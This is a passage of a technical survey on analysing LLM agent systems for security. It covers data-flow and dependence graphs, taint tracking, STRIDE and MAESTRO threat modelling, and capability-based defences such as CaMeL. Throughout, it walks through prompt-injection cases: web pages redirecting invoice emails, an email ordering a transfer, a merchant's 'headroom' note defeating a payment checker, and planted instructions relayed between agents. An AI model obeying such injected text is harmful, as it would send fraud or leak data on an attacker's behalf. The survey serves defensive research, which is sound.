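Li and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is only as complete as the recording. They had to add recording code to OpenClaw to capture how it assembles prompts, and a framework with coarser logs would produce broken paths. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the records, which may be hard to ensure when the agent has a shell on the machine that stores them. The reasoning nodes hold text that the model wrote, which may not reflect what drove its decision.

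### Paths never taken and paths not yet taken

Let R be the set of edges that some run of the system could use, D the declared edges in a graph drawn from source code, and O the edges observed in runs so far. If the static graph is sound and the records are accurate, then

O ⊆ R ⊆ D.

The static graph is better for showing that something can't happen, because the recorded graph omits edges that no run has used yet. But the static graph may include edges that no run could use, so records are better for showing that something can happen.

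Runtime discovery can break the second half of this relation, because a tool that arrives during a run may be in R but not in D. Records can reveal this when they contain an edge that is missing from the static graph, as when the reader calls `share_notes`. Such an edge means that the extractor missed something or the system has changed. Checking O against D takes little effort and doesn't require guessing which edges are possible.

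Records can also show details inside a single step. The two LangGraph versions of the approval step have the same declared graph, but in one of them a model interprets the person's answer. If the developer records all model calls, a trace of that version would contain an extra model call before the next step, and an analyst who noticed it would know to read the routing function.

But the absence of an edge from the records is weak evidence of safety. If each run independently takes a dangerous path with probability p, the probability that none of n runs takes it is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/1000, this is 37% after 1,000 runs and still 5% after 3,000. The calculation is less useful against attackers, who choose inputs that trigger the path even if it has never appeared in ordinary use. Similarly, if the person has approved all 500 drafts so far, the records contain no information about what happens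 after a refusal.

### Checking again after each change

When the graph changes during a run, a safety verdict applies only to the version the analyst checked. Repeating the check before each change takes effect would address this. A host that rebuilds its tool list before every model call, as Codex CLI does, could run the check at that point and keep the old list until the new one passes. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since graph searches like *Agentproof*'s are fast even on large graphs.

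Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026), in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, built a system that checks changes in this way. It monitors each agent for signs of overload, such as tool errors, long queues and a mixture of very different tasks. When the signs persist, a language model proposes to split the agent into two specialists with separate tools. The system then enforces three conditions:

- Neither new agent may have a tool or a level of trust that the original lacked.
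- Every item in the original agent's memory must go to an agent permitted to hold it, or the system must log why it dropped the item.
- The new team must first run alongside the old one on five tasks, with only the old agent's answers going to users. It must succeed at least as often and be either faster or less likely to expose sensitive data.

The first condition is the most interesting for graph analysis because it can make some repeated checks unnecessary. Suppose the original agent has tool set T₀, and every split gives the new agents only tools that their parent had. Then an agent produced after n splits has a tool set Tₙ that satisfies Tₙ ⊆ Tₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ T₀. If the original agent had no email tool, none of its descendants will have one. Sidik and colleagues' system splits an agent only once, but this argument works for any number of splits.

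The condition doesn't protect every property, however, because it compares sets of tools and ignores the edges between them. If the original agent could reach `send_email` only through an approval step, a new agent could receive the same tool without that step and still meet the condition. An analyst would have to run the deletion test again on the new graph. The argument also fails if an MCP server adds a tool to the original set, or if that set includes a shell.

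In the main experiment, splitting the agent in two raised success on coding tasks from 3.3% to 61.7%. A random split achieved 53.3%, so most of the benefit came from simply having two agents. The tools were stand-ins that returned artificial results. In a small test with five real Python files, each containing one bug, both the single agent and the pair succeeded in all 15 trials. These experiments mainly measured task success and exposure of sensitive data, and they don't establish how reliably the conditions would stop an unsafe change.

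The trial also has only five tasks, so a new team that fails on one task in ten has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of completing all five without a failure. Sidik and colleagues withhold the new team's answers from users during the trial, but they describe no way to hold back its actions. If the agents had real tools such as email, the trial might send every message twice.

Checks of this kind also need a change the host can detect, such as a new tool list or a proposed split. When an agent writes a script and runs it in a shell it already has, the host detects only another call to a tool that was in the graph from the beginning.

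## What do data-flow graphs and threat-model diagrams capture?

To find out whether a stranger's web page can affect an email, an analyst has to know how information moves through the system. Two kinds of picture with confusingly similar names show this, data-flow graphs and the data-flow diagrams used in threat modeling.

A data-flow graph comes from program analysis. A program computes it from code, and its edges show which values may influence which others. A data-flow diagram comes from threat modelling, the practice of searching a design for possible attacks, and people usually draw it by hand. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) lists four elements shared by all styles of data-flow diagram: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. Analysts also draw trust boundaries, which mark zones with different privilege levels, according to *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*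 (2026).

### The email system drawn both ways

The hand-written loop is the easiest build to turn into a data-flow graph. The graph has an edge from each line that sets a value to each line that may use it. The search result enters `history`, the model reads `history` and produces `reply`, and `reply.args` goes to a tool. If the analyser detects that both notes functions open the same file, the graph also contains a path from the search result to the arguments of `send_email`.

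The data-flow diagram has three external entities (websites, the person who approves, and the email's recipient), four processes (`reader`, `sender`, `web_search` and `send_email`) and one store. Of its eleven flows, six are the data edges of the common graph and five connect the system to the external entities: the request to a website, the page it returns, the draft, the person's answer and the finished email. One trust boundary lies between the system and the websites, and another between the system and the recipient.

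| Visible only in the data-flow graph | Visible only in the data-flow diagram |
|---|---|
| The person and `send_email` receive the same `reply.args`, so the approved email is the one that goes out | Strangers write the web pages |
| The recipient and the text are separate arguments | The recipient is outside the company |
| A search result can influence the next search query | In the MCP build, another company may run the notes server |

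Threat-model diagrams capture facts about ownership and trust, which no compiler can find in the code. The facts in data-flow graphs are too detailed for most people to draw. An analyst who wants both has to combine the two. The common graph's `data` edges don't do this, because they include neither the separate arguments from data-flow graphs nor the trust boundaries from threat-model diagrams.

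### Program dependence graphs

The data-flow graph omits one important connection. The person's answer never becomes part of the email, so no data edge leads from the answer to `send_email`, although it decides whether the email goes out. A program dependence graph, which Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren described in 1987, includes such connections. Here is the core of the loop again, without its exit:

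```
1  reply = model(history, tools)
2  if reply.tool == "send_email" and not person_agrees(reply.args):
3      result = "refused"
   else:
4      result = tools[reply.tool](**reply.args)
5  history += [reply, result]
```

An analyser builds the graph in four steps:

1. It draws the control-flow graph, which shows the possible order of the lines: 1→2, 2→3, 2→4, 3→5, 4→5 and 5→1.
2. It adds a data dependence from line s to line t if s sets a value that t reads, and some path from s to t doesn't overwrite it. This gives 1→2, 1→4, 1→5, 3→5, 4→5, 5→1 and 5→5.
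3. It adds a control dependence from s to t if the branch at s determines whether t runs. This gives 2→3 and 2→4.
4. It keeps the dependences and discards the edges that only show order.

The edge 2→4 represents the approval. The analyser follows edges backward from a line to find everything that may influence it. This set is called a slice.

Slices can distinguish the two LangGraph versions of the approval step, which have the same common graph. If code checks the person's answer, the slice of that check leads back to the person. If a model picks the branch, the slice also includes the conversation and the web pages copied into it. The person reads the draft too, but an analyst would stop at the person because the step exists to rely on their judgement. A schema that records what each routing decision depends on would therefore be more faithful than one that only labels edges "conditional".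 The extractor would have to analyse the inside of each routing function, which neither *Agentproof* nor AgentFlow does.

### Taint tracking and the model call

Taint tracking uses these dependences to follow untrusted data. The analyst chooses sources, such as `web_search`, and sinks, such as `send_email`. The tracker marks everything that comes from a source, along with any value that marked data helps produce. If a marked value reaches a sink, the tracker raises an alarm.

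For ordinary code, the copying rule is simple. If `c = a + b` and `a` has the mark, so does `c`. The difficulty is line 1 of the loop, where the model reads its whole context and produces a reply. Any token in the context may influence any token of the output, so the only sound rule marks the reply if anything in the context has a mark. Let Γᵢ be the context at step i. Then

taint(replyᵢ) = the union of taint(m) over all m in Γᵢ.

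The context normally only grows (Γᵢ ⊆ Γᵢ₊₁), so a mark that enters it never leaves. Compaction doesn't remove marks, because the model writes the summary and the summary inherits them. After the reader's first search, all its queries and notes have the mark. The sender gets the mark when it reads the notes, and from then on every email raises an alarm, even if the user dictated the recipient and the text.

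*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) deliberately adopts this rule. Once a model has read contaminated text, everything it writes counts as contaminated until a procedure outside the model clears it. The paper argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether the text influenced the model, so it accepts false alarms in order to miss nothing. The rule is reasonable for stopping worms, but it adds almost nothing to the common graph's description of the email system, where the path from `web_search` to `send_email` already showed the same risk.

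An alternative is to mark an output only if it contains text from the source. This is much more precise, but it misses paraphrase. If a web page says that invoices now go to a new supplier and the reader summarises this in its own words, the summary may contain no copied text. This method also misses influence on choices, such as when a page persuades the sender to email the finance department today rather than next week but contributes no words to the message. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers trace evidence through agents, makes the related point that a web page can be safe to summarise but unsafe if it determines who receives an email.

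### NeuroTaint: estimating influence after the run

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, look for a rule between these extremes. Their tool, NeuroTaint, reads the log of a finished run and builds a graph with one node for each tool call. When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint stores the taint labels next to the content, so it can restore them if the agent reads that content days later. This works well for the notes store if NeuroTaint monitors both the write and the read.

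For each call to a sink, it applies up to five tests, from cheap to expensive:

- It adds a unique string to each source's output and checks whether the string appears in the sink's arguments.
- It measures how much text the source and an argument share. The threshold is 15% of the shorter text.
- It converts both texts to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compares them.
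- It splits a long source into chunks and compares each chunk separately, because one malicious paragraph has little effect on the embedding of a whole page.
- If these find nothing, it replaces the source's output with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still make the same call.

The last method is the most interesting because it tests for influence rather than similarity. But the published prompt has a judge model predict what the agent would do. Rerunning the agent with the neutral text would be more direct, although it would take several runs to account for the agent's randomness. The method could also miss two sources when either alone is enough to cause an action, because removing one at a time wouldn't change the action.

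Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios in 20 frameworks. In half of them, data is supposed to influence the sink. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, a system that controls information flow with labels on data:

| | Flows found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

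NeuroTaint found all 75 flows detectable from a unique string, shared text or chunks, 75 of the 85 that required comparing meaning, and 37 of the 40 where the source influenced only the agent's choice. It did well on the last two kinds, which a search for copied text would miss.

The comparison with FIDES is less informative. A detector that flagged every scenario would have an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1), which is better than FIDES's score. FIDES also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like an integration problem than a weakness of its method. It is designed to block risky paths, so an alarm on a path that turns out to be harmless isn't really an error by its own standard. On two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions rather than flows, the two tools scored almost the same.

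NeuroTaint's own figures may also be unreliable. At a threshold of 15%, a 40-character argument matches if it shares only six characters with the source. Taken literally, the published formula doesn't require those characters to be adjacent, so it would match almost any English text. The tested version is presumably stricter. Cai and colleagues also mention a much stricter similarity threshold, 0.95 instead of 0.60, for "safe-control policies". If these are the policies for the scenarios without a flow, the detector's settings depended on the right answer, and the true number of false alarms could be well above 16.

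The labels also make recall harder to interpret for better models, because they record whether data *should* reach the sink in a scenario, not whether it did in the run. NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the agent was Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1 mini. Much of this fall is probably because the stronger model ignored many of the attacks, so there was no flow to find, but recall counts those cases the same as real misses.

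NeuroTaint works after the run, so it cannot stop an email, but an investigator can use it to find the probable source of a bad action. It is also not sound, so an analyst who wants to prove that no web page can affect an email still needs the rule that marks everything.

### AgentArmor: a dependence graph during the run

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, apply program dependence graphs to agents more directly. AgentArmor, which they developed at ByteDance, extends its graph as the agent works and checks each tool call before it runs:

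1. It arranges the prompts, thoughts, tool calls and results in order.
2. It splits each tool call into a node for the tool's name and a node for each parameter.
3. A language model reads the earlier text and decides which prompts or results led to the choice of tool (a control dependence) and to each parameter (a data dependence).
4. A registry adds effects that don't appear in the trace. For example, `git_clone` creates a folder with content from the address it receives.
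5. The system gives each node a level of trust and secrecy, passes these levels along the edges, and aborts the run if a call breaks a rule.

In the paper's worked example, a user asks an agent to search for emails from Alex. One of these emails contains an instruction to send Alex ten dollars, and the agent tries to follow it by calling `create_trans`. The dependence graph connects the choice of this tool to the email rather than to the user's request, so the call inherits the email's low trust level and AgentArmor blocks it.

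Splitting tool calls into parts would also be useful in a common graph. In the email system, the notes are supposed to influence the text of the email but perhaps not its recipient, and certainly not whether the agent sends one. A single data edge from `sender` to `send_email` combines all three influences. With separate nodes for the text, the recipient and the decision to send, an analyst could forbid the harmful dependences and allow the useful one.

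Wang, Liu and colleagues tested AgentArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and many hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. The table includes two other defences: Progent, which uses a policy for each task to restrict tools, and CaMeL, which has a model write a program for the task and controls information flow in that program.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
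|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 73% |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% |
| Progent | 2% | 64% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 48% |

AgentArmor keeps nearly all the agent's usefulness. A sound rule on the same traces could not, because most tasks involve reading something untrusted and then acting. The second column makes AgentArmor look somewhat better than it is, because AgentArmor stops the whole run when it detects an attack, so the user's legitimate task also fails. Across all attack types, a GPT-4o agent with AgentArmor completed 48% of its tasks while under attack. The checks also take about 21 seconds per case, most of it spent building the graph.

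CaMeL's attack rate is probably lower because it derives its edges by following values through code, so it doesn't need a model to guess which value influenced which. AgentArmor's dependence analyser reads the attacker's text and might be misled by it. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the analyser's reasoning can be wrong, which leaves room for attacks, but the nine attack types in their test target the agent, not the analyser. The 3% attack success rate may therefore not hold against attackers who know about the analyser.

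Most of the remaining failures happen because the dependence graph doesn't show how far the user meant a delegation to extend. In one task, the user tells the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and "follow the instructions precisely", and the file contains the attacker's instruction. The graph is correct here, since the user did delegate the decision to the file. AgentArmor has a setting that forbids such delegation, which blocks more attacks but also stops legitimate tasks that work the same way.

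Both tools also change what an observed edge means, because their dependence edges estimate influence rather than record tool calls. An observed graph can then include edges that no run used and omit edges that some run did use, so both the presence and the absence of an edge are weaker evidence of what happened in the runs.

### STRIDE, one element at a time

Threat modellers avoid the problem of computing influence by asking people to think about each part of a diagram. The best-known method, Microsoft's STRIDE, is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In the version called STRIDE-per-element, each type of element has its own list of threats to consider:

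| Element | Threats to consider | A question about the email system |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | Can someone else approve an email in the person's name? |
| Process | All six | Can the sender use a tool that its developer didn't intend it to have? |
| Data store | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service | Who can change the notes, apart from the reader? |
| Data flow | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service | Can the draft change between approval and sending? |

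For the diagram above, this gives 3 × 2 + 4 × 6 + 1 × 3 + 11 × 3 = 66 combinations. Teams usually shorten the work by using trust boundaries. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, for example, focuses on flows that cross a boundary and assumes that flows within one are secure. In the email system, an analyst who drew a single boundary around both agents would not examine the notes that pass from the reader to the sender, even though a malicious web page reaches the email tool through those notes.

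An agent fits more than one row of the table. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, argues that an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The reader, for example, runs like a process, stores text from the web in its conversation history, passes that text to the sender, and decides what to do next, as a person would.

Drawing the agent as a process doesn't remove any threat categories, because a process already gets all six. But it does affect which questions people ask. If the diagram doesn't show the history as a separate store, people may not think to ask who can write to it. In a prompt injection, hidden text takes over the agent and makes it misuse permissions it legitimately has, so the attacker may never break into anything or gain a new permission.

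Bishop Fox gives the example of an assistant that books business trips. If it only looks up approved vendors and travel profiles in an internal database, it faces nearly the same threats as ordinary software would, so STRIDE is enough. Once it also calls the airlines' systems, a response from an airline could contain an instruction to skip the approval step. The assistant could also book a flight to the wrong San Jose without any attacker being involved, and STRIDE has no natural category for accidental errors.

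### MAESTRO's seven layers

Ken Huang of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposed a method specifically for agents, called MAESTRO. It divides a system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each (Huang, 2025, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*).

| Layer | Part of the email system | One of the listed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The models behind both agents | A hidden trigger in the model |
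| 2. Data operations | The notes store | Tampering with stored data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | LangGraph or AutoGen | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The server or container | A compromised container image |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and traces | False data that hides an incident |
| 6. Security and compliance | Any AI used as a safeguard | Inputs that evade the safeguard |
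| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users and other agents | Manipulation of the agent's goal |

The sixth layer cuts across all the others. An analyst assigns the system's parts to layers, considers the listed threats, and then looks for attacks that cross layers, such as a break-in at layer 4 that leads to false data at layer 2. The analyst then ranks the risks, plans countermeasures, puts them in place, and monitors the system. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) went out for open peer review with ten layers instead of seven.

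MAESTRO covers things the common graph has no nodes for, such as the logs and the server. But it is a checklist of places and has no rule for drawing connections between them. Bishop Fox recommends using it with STRIDE because STRIDE's diagrams add the actors and trust boundaries.

The layers are also rather loosely defined. Bishop Fox puts a prompt injection from an airline's website at layer 7, while *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) puts prompt injection at layer 1. If MAESTRO's creator and an experienced consultancy place the same kind of attack at opposite ends of the list, the layer label carries little information for an automated analysis.

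### Does MAESTRO find threats that STRIDE misses?

Huang says that STRIDE doesn't cover poisoned training data, unpredictable agents or collusion between agents, but he doesn't test this. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent. This shows that people can use MAESTRO, but not that it works better than STRIDE.

Leath and Huang added MAESTRO to TITO, a scanner that finds data flows in source code. On a demonstration agent with five tools, the extended scanner found 24 assets, 169 flows and nine threats. They emphasise a chain in which user input reaches the model, the model's output selects a tool, and the tool runs shell commands without any check. They say STRIDE alone can't reveal such chains. However, they don't report a scan of the same agent without MAESTRO, and the chain is an ordinary path in a data-flow graph. AgentFlow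 finds such paths without using layers.

The most direct comparison of MAESTRO and STRIDE is *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), which examines the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's standard for agents that shop and pay for a user. The team used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats and checked their coverage against STRIDE-GPT, a tool that has a language model apply STRIDE. Any advantage for MAESTRO here is hard to attribute to MAESTRO's layers, because the team had divided the protocol into five phases and five kinds of deployment before listing the threats. A team that did the same work with STRIDE might have found most of them too.

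Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) didn't test MAESTRO, but their study, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, helps explain where such differences come from. They applied three methods to a company's system for processing customer emails. The system had ten processes (three of them using language models), seven stores and 27 flows. They compared the results with a standard list of ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant.

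The STRIDE-based method covered three of the nine threats but missed prompt injection. The other two methods covered the same three plus prompt injection. One of them, ADMIn, uses much the same kind of diagram as the STRIDE-based method, but its catalogue of attacks includes prompt injection, so the difference between those two seems to come from the catalogue and not the graph. None of the three methods found "excessive agency", the risk that an agent has more freedom to act than it needs. The exact counts are weak evidence because they come from one system and the researchers had to match each method's threats to the standard list themselves.

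### Moving the boundaries inside the agent

Defenders of STRIDE can reply that the problem was an overly coarse diagram, not the method. If an agent acts as a store, a process and an actor, the analyst can draw it as several elements. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents on a user's own machine, does this by placing trust boundaries inside the agent's runtime and applying ordinary STRIDE categories where data crosses them. Tampering, for instance, includes model-controlled text passing through the tool dispatcher and becoming part of a command.

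In the email system, the analyst splits the sender into three elements: its history, which is a store; the model, which the analyst treats as an untrusted outsider; and the dispatcher, which is the code that runs tool calls. A trust boundary separates the model from the dispatcher. The usual STRIDE questions now lead the analyst to the important threats. Asking who can tamper with the history leads to the web pages, and asking whether the model can gain privileges through the dispatcher leads to the unapproved email.

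The new boundary also distinguishes the two kinds of approval. When code enforces approval, as in the original LangGraph build, the person's answer stays on the dispatcher's side. In the AutoGen build and the LangGraph version with a model in its routing function, the answer crosses the boundary to a model before the email goes out.

This reply seems largely right for attacks from outside. But it requires an analyst who already knows that the history and the dispatcher need separate boxes, and a method designed for agents can supply that knowledge. *ASTRIDE* (2025) keeps STRIDE and its diagrams but adds a seventh category, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents.

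Even a carefully divided diagram can miss a change in a prompt. In one attack on AP2 that Aviv and colleagues demonstrate, a user wants a camera for at most $50, and a checking agent is told to raise an alarm if a proposed payment exceeds that limit. A new release changes only the checking agent's prompt, so that the agent accepts exceptions the context seems to justify. The merchant then writes in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom". The checking agent raises no alarm, the user approves the payment authority, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera. All the signatures are valid, and the diagram's processes, stores, flows and boundaries are the same before and after the release. Aviv and colleagues recommend recording every prompt change as part of a release and moving the spending rule into ordinary code outside the model, where an analyst could find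 it in a dependence graph.

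## What do capability descriptions capture?

Unlike a data-flow graph, which describes an agent by the information that reaches it, a capability description covers what the agent is able and permitted to do. Security teams often want to know this first. Researchers use "capability" for three different things, and each preserves different facts about the email system.

### Three meanings of capability

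In the simplest sense, a capability is an entry in a list of tools. The hand-written loop gives the reader `web_search` and `write_notes`, and gives the sender `read_notes` and `send_email`. AgentFlow's capability nodes are entries of this kind. Such a list is easy to extract, but it may have the same entry for a tool that can email anyone and a tool that can email only colleagues.

Operating-system researchers use an older and stricter meaning. For them, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. A file path isn't a capability in this sense, because anyone can type a path and the system must then check separately whether they may open the file. An open file handle comes closer, because having the handle is itself the permission. The developer of the email system could build the sender this way:

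```
def email_to(address):
    return lambda text: send_email(address, text)

run(SENDER, {"read_notes": read_notes,
             "send_email": email_to("finance@example.com")}, task)
```

The sender can now email the finance department and nobody else. The model only writes text, so it can't hold a reference. The loop keeps the references in the `tools` dictionary, where the model can pick one by name but can't create another (unless it also has a shell). The tool names and the common graph are the same as before.

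CaMeL, a defence that Google DeepMind published in 2025, attaches capabilities to data rather than to agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) quotes its definition: "tags assigned to each individual value that describe control and data-flow relationships." According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the arguments and allows or denies the call, so a tag doesn't permit anything by itself.

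| Meaning | Belongs to | Example | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | an agent | the sender has `send_email` | Which agents can send email? |
| Object capability | a reference | a function that emails only the finance department | Whom can the sender email? |
| CaMeL's tag | a value | this address came from a web page | May this address be the recipient? |

### The confused deputy

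A hijacked reader can influence the emails that the sender writes, even though the reader's inventory lists no email tool. Suppose the reader finds a web page with a notice that all invoices must now go to a new address. The reader copies the notice into the notes, and the sender reads the notes and drafts an email to that address. The sender has then used its email permission on behalf of whoever wrote the page, who has no such permission.

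A confused deputy is a program that misuses its permissions on behalf of a user who lacks them. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a system directory that also held the billing records. A user without this permission named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. Object capabilities prevent this because the user would have to pass the compiler a reference to the file, and nobody can pass on a reference they don't have.

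This remedy works less well for language models. The reader can't give the sender an email reference, but the sender needs its own to do its job, and the notes can influence how it uses that reference. With the finance-only function, the web page can't redirect the email, but it can still change the text, and the attacker may only want to send the finance department a false invoice.

### Direct and reachable authority

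An agent's authority is therefore larger than its list of permissions. Let D(a) be the set of tools that agent a can call, and write a → b if something a produces can enter b's context. The reachable set R(a) is the union of D(b) over a itself and every agent that these arrows lead to from a. For the hand-written loop, this gives:

| | Direct | Reachable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | `web_search`, `write_notes` | all four tools | `read_notes`, `send_email` |
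| Sender | `read_notes`, `send_email` | `read_notes`, `send_email` | none |
| Author of a web page | none | all four tools | all four tools |

The two agents have four direct permissions and six reachable ones. The last row probably matters most, since it describes a stranger with no account on the system. `send_email` is reachable only through an approval that code enforces.

In the AutoGen build, the agents share one conversation. The sender can therefore influence the reader too, so the sender's reachable set grows to all four tools. The inventory is the same in both builds, so it doesn't faithfully describe reachable authority.

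Similarly, dividing tools among specialist agents doesn't reduce the authority they can reach if a coordinator relays text freely between them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a database agent, an email agent, and an orchestrator that has no tools and calls the other two. Only two direct permissions exist, one for each specialist. But if the orchestrator passes each agent's answers to the other, all three agents can reach both tools, which makes six agent-tool pairs.

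Reachable sets over-approximate influence and, like a single data edge, don't distinguish influence over an email's text from influence over its recipient. But they show that a web page could influence the email, which ordinary access checks miss because the mail server accepts the sender's credential whether the user or the page chose the recipient. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which specific actions are authorised.

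### Rules that forbid combinations

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can hide an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch private data and send it out. MCP users can easily create this combination by accident because they connect tools from different sources. A single server can also provide all three. GitHub's MCP server could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can write, and could publish what it found in a pull request.

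Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval of its actions.

The two rules can give different results for the email system. Suppose the email account can send messages but not read them, and the notes contain only material from the web. The system then has no private data, so the trifecta is incomplete. Yet a web page could still cause the system to send a fraudulent email in the company's name. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft. Under Meta's rule, the company's email account can count as a sensitive system,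 so the whole email system has all three properties.

The verdict also depends on what the analyst counts as one agent, and on how they classify the notes:

| What the analyst examines | A | B | C | Verdict under the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | yes | no | yes, its queries leave the company | allowed |
| Sender alone, notes count as internal data | no | yes | yes | allowed |
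| Sender alone, notes count as web content | yes | yes | yes | needs supervision |
| AutoGen team with one shared conversation | yes | yes | yes | needs supervision |

An analyst who checks each agent separately and trusts the company's own notes would approve the system in the first two rows, even though the confused-deputy attack works on it. Meta's wording allows this mistake because it describes a new session as one with a fresh context window. The sender starts with a fresh context, but the notes carry the attacker's text into it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example that spans two days. On Monday an agent saves the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. It is safer to count property A whenever a data path leads back to an untrusted source, no matter how many sessions lie between them.

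Whether a build meets the requirement for supervision also depends on the form of approval. The original LangGraph build meets it, but the AutoGen build arguably doesn't, because no code enforces the person's answer.

Willison objects that A and C, a pair Meta's diagram had labelled "safe", can be harmful even without B. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can't affect anything that matters to its user. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's definition of B makes the rule easier to defend, but it requires someone to decide which systems are sensitive, and an extractor can't find that in the code.

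### How CaMeL works, and where it stops

CaMeL controls individual values, so it can allow some combinations that these rules would forbid. It works in four steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts what the program needs from untrusted text.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the capabilities of every value, including values derived from other values.
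4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the developer's policies to the arguments' capabilities.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. Text in that email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads it. It might make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but the interpreter records that the address came from the email, so a policy can require the user's approval before the reminder is sent. In the running example, a policy could let the text come from the web but require the recipient to come from the user.

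This security makes an agent slower and less able to complete tasks. In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that CaMeL stopped practically every attack but completed only 53% of the tasks, compared with 79% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also took about nine times as long per AgentDojo task as an undefended agent. The privileged model must plan everything before it sees any data, which is a serious handicap when the next step depends on what the agent finds. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, CaMeL completed none. Small models may be unable to write the program at all. In a case from *CapLite* (2026), CaMeL with a 1.7-billion-parameter model made 30 model calls without running any tools.

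CaMeL's protection also doesn't automatically extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team from a database agent, a notification agent and an orchestrator, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but a database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original programs. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's privileged model therefore read the planted instruction and added an email to its program.

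They also prove that this problem extends beyond one example. Suppose that a user can ask any agent to call any of its tools and pass the result to another agent. If even one tool returns untrusted data, defending each agent separately never fully protects a team in which agents call one another as tools. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool output, and a set of variables, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read.

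Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so the results on usefulness are more informative. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it for those two by less than one point more. This kind of security therefore seems to reduce usefulness less as models improve. However, the proof covers agents that call one another, not agents that communicate through a shared store, as the reader and sender do.

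### What has followed CaMeL

Newer defences try to keep the agent free to change its plan. They differ in what they would check about the recipient of an email:

| Defence | Check on the recipient |
|---|---|
| CaMeL | Do the address's origin and permitted readers satisfy the policy? |
| Progent | Do the rules for this task allow the address? |
| AuthGraph | Did the address come from the source this task calls for? |
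| PACE | Does the user's request authorise this email, and can untrusted data influence it? |

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses rules about tool names and arguments, such as allowing `send_email` only to one address. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and may propose changes during the run. A change takes effect automatically only if every call the new rules allow was already allowed. Any other change needs approval. A solver checks this condition exactly, so a hijacked model can't gain permissions without approval.

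On AgentDojo, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval. But Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as a page that leads a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

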